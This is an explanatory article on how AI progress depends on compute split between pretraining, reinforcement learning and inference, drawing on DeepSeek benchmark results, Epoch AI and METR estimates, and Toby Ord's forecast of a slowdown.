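Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and used to work on AI chips at Google, tried to work out the balance between stages from how much people use the models. He explained the calculation in an April 2026 blackboard lecture for Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in MatX.

A larger model learns more from each token of training text but costs more to run. A developer that expects heavy use can train a smaller model on more text, which costs more to train but less to run. Pope's rule of thumb is that when one cost rises as another falls, their total is usually lowest where the two are equal. For example, for positive x, x + 1/x is lowest when x is 1, where both terms are equal.

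He applies this to pretraining, RL and inference together. With N active weights and D tokens at each stage, the number of operations is:

- pretraining: 6 · N · D_pre
- RL: between 2 and 6 · N · D_RL
- inference: 2 · N · D_inf

Processing a token takes two operations per weight, and learning from it takes another four. The figure for RL is a range because the model has to generate every rollout, but the developer may train on only some of them. Pope also guesses that generating text uses chips about 30% as efficiently as training does. Dividing by 0.3 to account for this raises the figure for generation from 2 to 6.7, close to pretraining's 6, and puts RL between 6.7 and 20.

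If the developer spends the same on pretraining, RL and serving users, N cancels out. Users should then receive about as many tokens as the model was pretrained on, and RL should use about two thirds as many, according to Pope's rounded figures.

He then estimates how many tokens users receive. A model that produces 50 million tokens a second for two months produces about 260 trillion, which he rounds to 200 trillion. Patel had heard an unconfirmed figure of 150 trillion for a leading model's pretraining, so the result is plausible. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per weight gives 2 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion active weights, so developers would be using roughly 100 times that amount. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek used 20 times the Chinchilla amount for V3, 34 times for V4-Pro and 123 times for V4-Flash.

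The part about inference has some independent support. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* earlier compared the 36 trillion tokens a year that OpenAI was then generating with the roughly 10 trillion used to train a model. Each token takes about three times as much compute in training, so the two used similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development. But if final training runs are a small part of research and development, inference must have used far more compute than those runs did. Pope's rule may describe a company's whole compute budget better than the training of one model.

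Pope's even split between pretraining and RL has much less support, because he assumes it. Patel suggested giving half the compute to inference and a quarter to each training stage, and Pope agreed that this was just as valid. The rule of equal costs also depends on the shape of the curves. For example, x² + 1/x is lowest where the second term is twice the first. Because pretraining and RL both improve the model, the best split depends on how much more each would improve it, and in the chess experiments this favoured pretraining. SemiAnalysis's estimate for late 2026 is that RL and other post-training use about eight times as much compute as pretraining. Pope offers his figures as guesswork with large margins of error, and they are more useful for estimating the size of training runs than for judging what RL contributes.

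### New models on an old base

Comparing two models built on the same base should isolate the effect of later training. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and RL alone therefore produced 18 months of progress. If so, o1's large lead over GPT-4o on AIME 2024 did not come from a better pretrained model. Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining than GPT-4.5 is consistent with their claim.

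However, the word "alone" is too strong. According to the same article, OpenAI combines data from its various post-training programmes and feeds it back into mid-training, so two models with the same original pretraining can have learned from different text before RL began. Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI buys hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, as practice environments, so the later models had new material to learn from as well as more compute. The analysts do not attribute their claim that the models share a base to an OpenAI announcement.

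DeepSeek's releases allow a better-documented comparison. To make V3.1-Terminus cheaper to run on long texts, DeepSeek changed how the model selects earlier tokens to read and continued pretraining for another 946 billion tokens. It then gave the resulting model, V3.2-Exp, the same kind of post-training as V3.1-Terminus. The two models had similar benchmark scores, and people who compared their answers rated them about equally. DeepSeek then scaled up post-training for V3.2 and reported that the model performed comparably to GPT-5.

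This is fairly good evidence that the later gain came from post-training, since the change to the base model had made little difference by itself. The extra pretraining text came from the same mix as before and served to adapt the model to the new mechanism, so the result doesn't show that more pretraining is useless. DeepSeek also made an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, by training only on reasoning data and reducing the penalty for long answers. It reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but longer answers require more inference compute.

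### New base models

DeepSeek ran the same tests on the base models of V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, before any post-training. V4-Pro, the largest, scored only slightly higher than V3.2 on the mathematics benchmark MATH (64.5 against 60.5), but much higher on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests recall of facts (55.2 against 28.3). V4-Flash scored 57.4 on MATH and 30.1 on SimpleQA-Verified.

Post-training largely preserved that pattern. DeepSeek put both V4 models through the same pipeline and trained each to work in several modes, with different penalties for length. In the tests, answers without thinking had a limit of 8,000 tokens, while the Max mode allowed 384,000:

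| Benchmark | Flash, no thinking | Pro, no thinking | Flash, Max | Pro, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 23.1 | 45.0 | 34.1 | 57.9 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 31.7 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| Apex (harder mathematics) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 33.0 | 38.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 55.2 | 56.8 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks at a command line) | 49.1 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 67.9 |

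By the six-operations rule, V4-Pro's pretraining took about four times as much compute as V4-Flash's. In Max mode, V4-Pro leads by 24 points on factual questions and 11 on command-line tasks, but by less than a point on the HMMT problems. Long thinking, by contrast, adds 54 to 64 points on HMMT and only 11 to 13 on factual questions.

The HMMT scores are too close to 100% to show much difference between the two models, but the Apex scores are well below 100%, and V4-Pro leads by only 5 points there. This suggests that most of the measured gain in competition mathematics comes from what happens after pretraining. However, even the smaller model was trained on 32 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code, so the comparison can't show what RL would have achieved without that data, or that mathematics needs little pretraining.

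Distillation may also have narrowed the gap. If any of V4-Flash's teachers were built on the larger base model, some of that model's ability could have passed to V4-Flash. The difference between the modes combines two effects, because DeepSeek both trained the model to think for longer and gave it more tokens to do so.

The 11-point lead on command-line tasks is a reason not to generalise from mathematics. These tasks require knowledge of many programs and their quirks as well as reasoning, and a larger base model may have more of that knowledge. They are also closer to the work that developers now want models to do.

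### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks to put models of different generations on one scale. The best score has risen faster since about April 2024, a period that largely overlaps with the era of reasoning models. A supporter of RL could reasonably cite this as evidence that RL sped up overall progress, not only progress on the competition problems it suits best.

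OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in trend. That gap doesn't rule out RL as the cause, because a change in trend is hard to date exactly. But several other things changed in the same period. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to 1.7 million. More hardware lets a company run more experiments and improve every stage of training.

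Inference compute is even harder to separate from RL, because a model's score on the index also includes what it gains from longer answers. Tools can also raise a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, V4-Pro's score rose from 37.7% to 48.2% when DeepSeek let it search the web and run programs, with no change to its weights.

Better data, including examples bought from experts, could also have raised scores through mid-training and SFT. Distillation from competitors is less of a problem here than in most comparisons, because the trend follows the best model at each date and a distilled model doesn't usually outperform the model it was distilled from. But a company can also distil its own specialist models into its next model, as DeepSeek did.

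A developer could separate some of these causes by combining old and new training stages. DeepSeek, for example, could apply V4's post-training to V3.2's base model and V3.2's post-training to V4's base models, then test these and the original pairings with the same tools and token limit. The four sets of scores would show how much each change contributes alone and how much depends on having both.

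## What the dispute means for forecasts

To forecast AI progress from a trend, you have to assume that the causes of the trend will continue. Pretraining and RL have different limits, so the three views of RL lead to different expectations about how fast models will improve, which tasks they will improve on, and how much they will cost to use.

If RL mainly selects among abilities that a base model already has, it can improve each base model only so much. Scores should jump when developers first apply a lot of RL, then improve only as fast as base models do. The broadest gains should come from new base models, because pretraining covers so many subjects. Selection can also make a model cheaper to use. If a model completes a task in 10% of its attempts and a program can check the result, a user needs ten attempts on average. At 80%, the user needs 1.25, so the cost falls by a factor of eight,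 provided the attempts don't get longer.

If RL creates abilities, progress can continue without a better base model, as long as developers find new tasks that provide useful rewards. Models may overtake the best people at those tasks, as AlphaZero did at chess. Whether they also improve at other tasks depends on how far the new skills transfer. The effect on the price of using models is less clear, because a newly discovered method may take many steps to carry out, but developers can later distil it into a smaller model.

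If models learn little from RL for the compute it uses, progress should slow once RL takes up much of the training budget, because developers can no longer make up for this by multiplying RL compute. Ord also expects the gains to stay close to the tasks that developers train on. Since he attributes most of RL's benefit to longer reasoning, each new ability should also take a lot of compute to use.

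### A boost that can happen only once

RL compute can grow much faster than a developer's total compute budget only while it is a small part of that budget. Some of the progress since o1 may therefore come from rapid growth in RL compute that developers can't repeat.

Suppose, with invented figures, that RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows 100-fold a year, while pretraining grows fivefold. The two are equal when 0.01 · 100ᵗ = 5ᵗ, which gives t = log 100 / log 20, or about a year and a half. This is what would happen if both continued to grow at the same rates:

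| Years | Pretraining | RL | Total | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 600 | 17% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 12,500 | 80% |
| 3 | 12,500 | 1,000,000 | 1,012,500 | 99% |

In the first year, the total budget grows sixfold, only a little faster than pretraining. It would have to grow 21-fold in the second year and 81-fold in the third. If the developer can increase the budget only fivefold a year, growth in RL compute has to slow to about fivefold as well. Moving the remaining pretraining compute into RL would help only once, and if the two had equal shares, it would at most double RL compute.

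RL compute then grows about fivefold a year (0.7 tenfold steps), down from a hundredfold (two steps). If each step adds the same number of points, as in OpenAI's chart for o1, the yearly gain from RL falls by 65%, even though RL is as effective as before. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Ord's claim that RL has a shallow slope. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, but another millionfold increase would multiply the cost by about a million.

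RL compute can keep growing after it matches pretraining compute. A developer can reuse an old base model and put a year's compute into RL, so the ceiling is the largest run it can afford. The argument also covers only compute, and better algorithms or practice tasks could keep progress going after RL reaches that ceiling.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the ceiling

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in 2025, applied this argument to actual models. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, using about ten times as much RL compute to train it. Total training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably catch up with total training compute by 2026, and its growth would then slow to the same fourfold rate.

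It is uncertain how much compute RL started from. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 20% of its base model's pretraining compute, but DeepSeek's later figures for GPU-hours imply about 5%. For NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the share was under 1%. The starting point matters less when growth is this fast. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months from R1's level, it would catch up with the largest training runs, now at 10²⁶ operations, in about 11 months, allowing for the growth of those runs too. If the estimate for R1 were four times too high, RL would catch up only three months later.

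Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected a similar expansion. He wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Going from $1 million to $1 billion requires three tenfold increases, which would take one year at the pace from o1 to o3.

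Epoch AI also said that RL might stall before it reached the ceiling, because developers might not find or generate enough hard and varied problems, and might need many costly experiments to learn which problems and rewards work. But if most of the gains so far had come from better data and algorithms, progress could remain fast after compute growth slowed.

At least one company seems to have reached the ceiling ahead of this schedule, since Ord read xAI's July 2025 chart for Grok 4 as showing equal compute for RL and pretraining. Others, including DeepSeek, were still far from it that December. Fast growth in RL is ending at different times in different companies, so a sharp slowdown in the industry's overall progress was never very likely.

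Growth in the whole compute budget may slow as well. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that within a few years the top companies may hold so much of the total that their growth will depend on chip production. Speeding up production would be difficult because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If the budget grew 2.5-fold a year, RL compute in the example above would grow by only 0.4 tenfold steps a year, a fifth of its original pace.

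*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect abilities, measured by the length of task a model can complete. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of this length. If the length had been doubling every four months, it would then double every eight, growing 2.8-fold a year instead of eightfold.

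### Ord's forecast

Ord expects a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a 2026 exchange with readers, he says that RL compute can still grow tenfold twice. The first increase would bring it up to the level of pretraining compute. He thinks the second is affordable because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times the usual compute. He suggests that scaling may then matter about half as much as it used to, but he doesn't claim that overall progress will be half as fast.

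He adds that benchmarks may not show the slowdown. Scores can keep rising because companies spend more on inference, and a test that ignores cost will hardly show the difference. RL also mainly improves tasks that a program can check and that companies care about, so benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to other tasks. These cautions are reasonable, but they make the forecast harder to test, because benchmark scores could rise even if it were correct.

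A post called *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that the fast trend will end soon. If growth in RL compute is the cause, the trend can probably last little more than another year. If inference is the main cause, as Ord argues, progress will also soon return to its pre-2024 pace.

### The reply that pretraining has only paused

Other forecasters expect pretraining to become the main source of progress again once developers have larger clusters of chips. Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Transformer that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". On his account, developers put compute into RL because it produced larger gains for the same compute, and they will return to pretraining when the gains from RL level off.

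*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives a reason based on hardware. Developers have to serve models as well as train them, and most older hardware could not efficiently serve models as large as the 2024 clusters could train. Newer Nvidia systems, installed in large numbers during 2026, make models of that size practical to serve. Google and Anthropic were also getting Google chips that could serve even larger models, so the post predicted that they would take the next step in scale in late 2026 or early 2027.

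Ord treats the cost of serving large models as part of the reason pretraining stalled. He accepts that the scaling laws for next-token loss may still hold, but he doubts the practical value of further pretraining. Developers have already used most books, and training on more forum comments may lower the loss without making a model much more useful. Larger clusters remove the obstacle of serving costs but don't fix the shortage of useful new text.

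There are signs that pretraining has resumed. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems after 18 months on one base model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was also a large improvement on earlier models, as described in the post *Over eight months of progress in two*. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without giving details, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that the company had also scaled up or improved pretraining. If he is right, the improvement is evidence for the selection view, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

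Even if pretraining does resume, it has limits of its own. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding can't sustain the present growth in pretraining compute beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success. Natural text will run out at around the same time. Repeating this decade's increase in compute would then take until about 2050. Nesov also thinks RL may mostly elicit existing abilities, in which case it couldn't replace pretraining as a source of progress.

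### Whether the cost of using models lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) responds separately to Ord's argument about inference costs. It agrees that RL's gains come largely through longer answers, but finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

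At that rate, an extra cost like the one Ord measured for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which used up to 30 times as many tokens to get its best results, would disappear in about a year and a half to two years. Users who always want the newest ability would still pay a high price, because each new model would bring a new extra cost. Whether this limits progress depends on how that price compares with what they would pay a person for the same work.

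The cost may not keep falling so fast. Epoch AI notes that very small models may be unable to act as capable general agents, and that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in other uses. But hardware is helping to lower the cost. According to Epoch AI, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

Epoch AI also calls Ord's evidence on RL's returns thin, and suggests that better algorithms and more varied practice tasks have probably improved those returns since o3.

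### What the 2026 results show

The best-known measure of the trend is the 50% time horizon, published by the testing organisation METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling about every seven months, but for models released since 2023 the doubling time has been closer to four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks in its update of 20 November and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

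METR warns against reading too much into such measurements. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes the words "are getting harder to measure". An earlier revision showed how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new set of tasks and new testing software raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

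The same proportional increase in task length can be harder for AI systems at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may have occurred because difficulty rose so little in that range.

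A separate METR study, published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, points to a cause of progress that forecasts based on compute leave out. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to AI systems helping with research.

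Progress at one leading company sped up when the compute argument suggested it might slow, which weakens any forecast of a slowdown in 2026. RL could also have broad effects even if it teaches only narrow skills. AI research involves a lot of programming and experiments with measurable results, which suit RL well. A model that RL has made better at this work could help developers improve pretraining, and better pretraining could improve abilities that RL did not train.

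The evidence has gaps, however. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the acceleration is clear only if you count Anthropic's unreleased models. The released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the report, so outsiders can't judge how long the acceleration might last.

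Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the pace of progress rose. If AI made half of the necessary work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. Schulman made the same point in Patel's September discussion, saying that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

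Records of everyday work suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that models could complete in OpenAI's real research grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them. He uses little data from Anthropic, where the trend may differ. Models may also be improving quickly on tests and slowly at messy work, which would fit Ord's expectation.

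A more direct test of Ord's view is to stop a model from writing any reasoning before its answer. If recent progress came mainly from longer thinking, performance under this condition should improve slowly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Because Astra solved nearly all their tasks, they give a wide range of 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above their forecast for 2028.

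This result counts against the idea that models have improved only by reasoning for longer. It doesn't establish which training stage caused the improvement. A larger or better base model could explain it, and Epoch AI notes that the growth of reasoning without written steps does not seem to come from RL. But Yu and colleagues found that RL can improve a small model's direct answers on some puzzles, so RL may have contributed.

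### Tasks that are hard to repeat

Forecasters also have to predict which tasks models will get better at. Dwarkesh Patel's condition is that developers must be able to repeat a task easily as well as check it, which would help explain why models have been slow to learn computer use (operating ordinary websites and programs).

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel mentions two other reasons. Pretraining data contains far less good material that combines text with images, and video of a screen fills a model's context much faster than text does. The first reason is a limit of pretraining, so computer use does not test his condition in isolation. A selection theorist could say that RL has had few pretrained abilities to select from.

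Patel expects repetition to become less of an obstacle as better coding models build the copies of common applications that RL needs. Rebuilding a whole application is also good training for the coding models. If computer use improves quickly once good copies are easy to make, his explanation that engineering problems slowed progress will look right.

Copies won't help with a court case or a day's trading, so models would have to apply a general skill learned elsewhere to such work. Patel sees a hint of that skill's limits in Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may get worse when they have to handle long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He asks whether raising spending on RL environments from billions of dollars to a trillion would produce a model that can learn any job within its context.

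METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the prediction that RL most improves performance on tasks with checkable answers. They could also mean that models' judgement is improving from a low starting point, but one round of tests can't show how fast.

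If RL transfers poorly, different companies' models should also grow less alike, since each company chooses its own training tasks. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that this was already happening, with some companies focusing on coding and others on business or consumer uses. Epoch AI's scores from September show a modest difference of this kind. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Capabilities Index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

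### What to look for by 2028

One commenter on *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* expected the trend to change slope once RL used as much compute as pretraining, and thought the new slope would be visible only in 2026 and 2027. By 2028 there should be enough data from that period to compare the views.

The selection view would gain the most support if larger base models brought broad improvements, including on tasks without written reasoning and in subjects developers had not trained on, while more RL on an old base model soon stopped helping. It would gain further support if a base model, given a checker and thousands of attempts, could solve most of the problems its RL-trained version could.

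The best evidence for the creation view would be a model that kept learning to solve new kinds of problem through RL on the same base model, when the base model alone still failed at them after thousands of attempts. A marked improvement on METR's judgement tasks would also count, provided the developer had done no RL on similar tasks. Otherwise, the improvement might only show that the developer had found a way to reward judgement.

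If Ord is right, progress will slow even as training budgets continue to grow. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. At the older pace of doubling about every seven months, it would grow about 11-fold. The difference is large enough to detect despite the uncertainty in METR's estimates, as long as METR has enough long tasks. Because Ord expects inference spending to hide some of the slowdown, the fairest comparison would give old and new models the same inference budget. If he is right, the gap between checkable tasks and other tasks should also widen, and new abilities should still be expensive at launch.

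A slowdown by itself wouldn't prove him right. Amodei has called for leading developers to slow down voluntarily, and according to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If they slow down, progress could return to its older pace even though RL's returns haven't fallen. Conversely, help from AI researchers could keep the trend rising after RL's returns have fallen.
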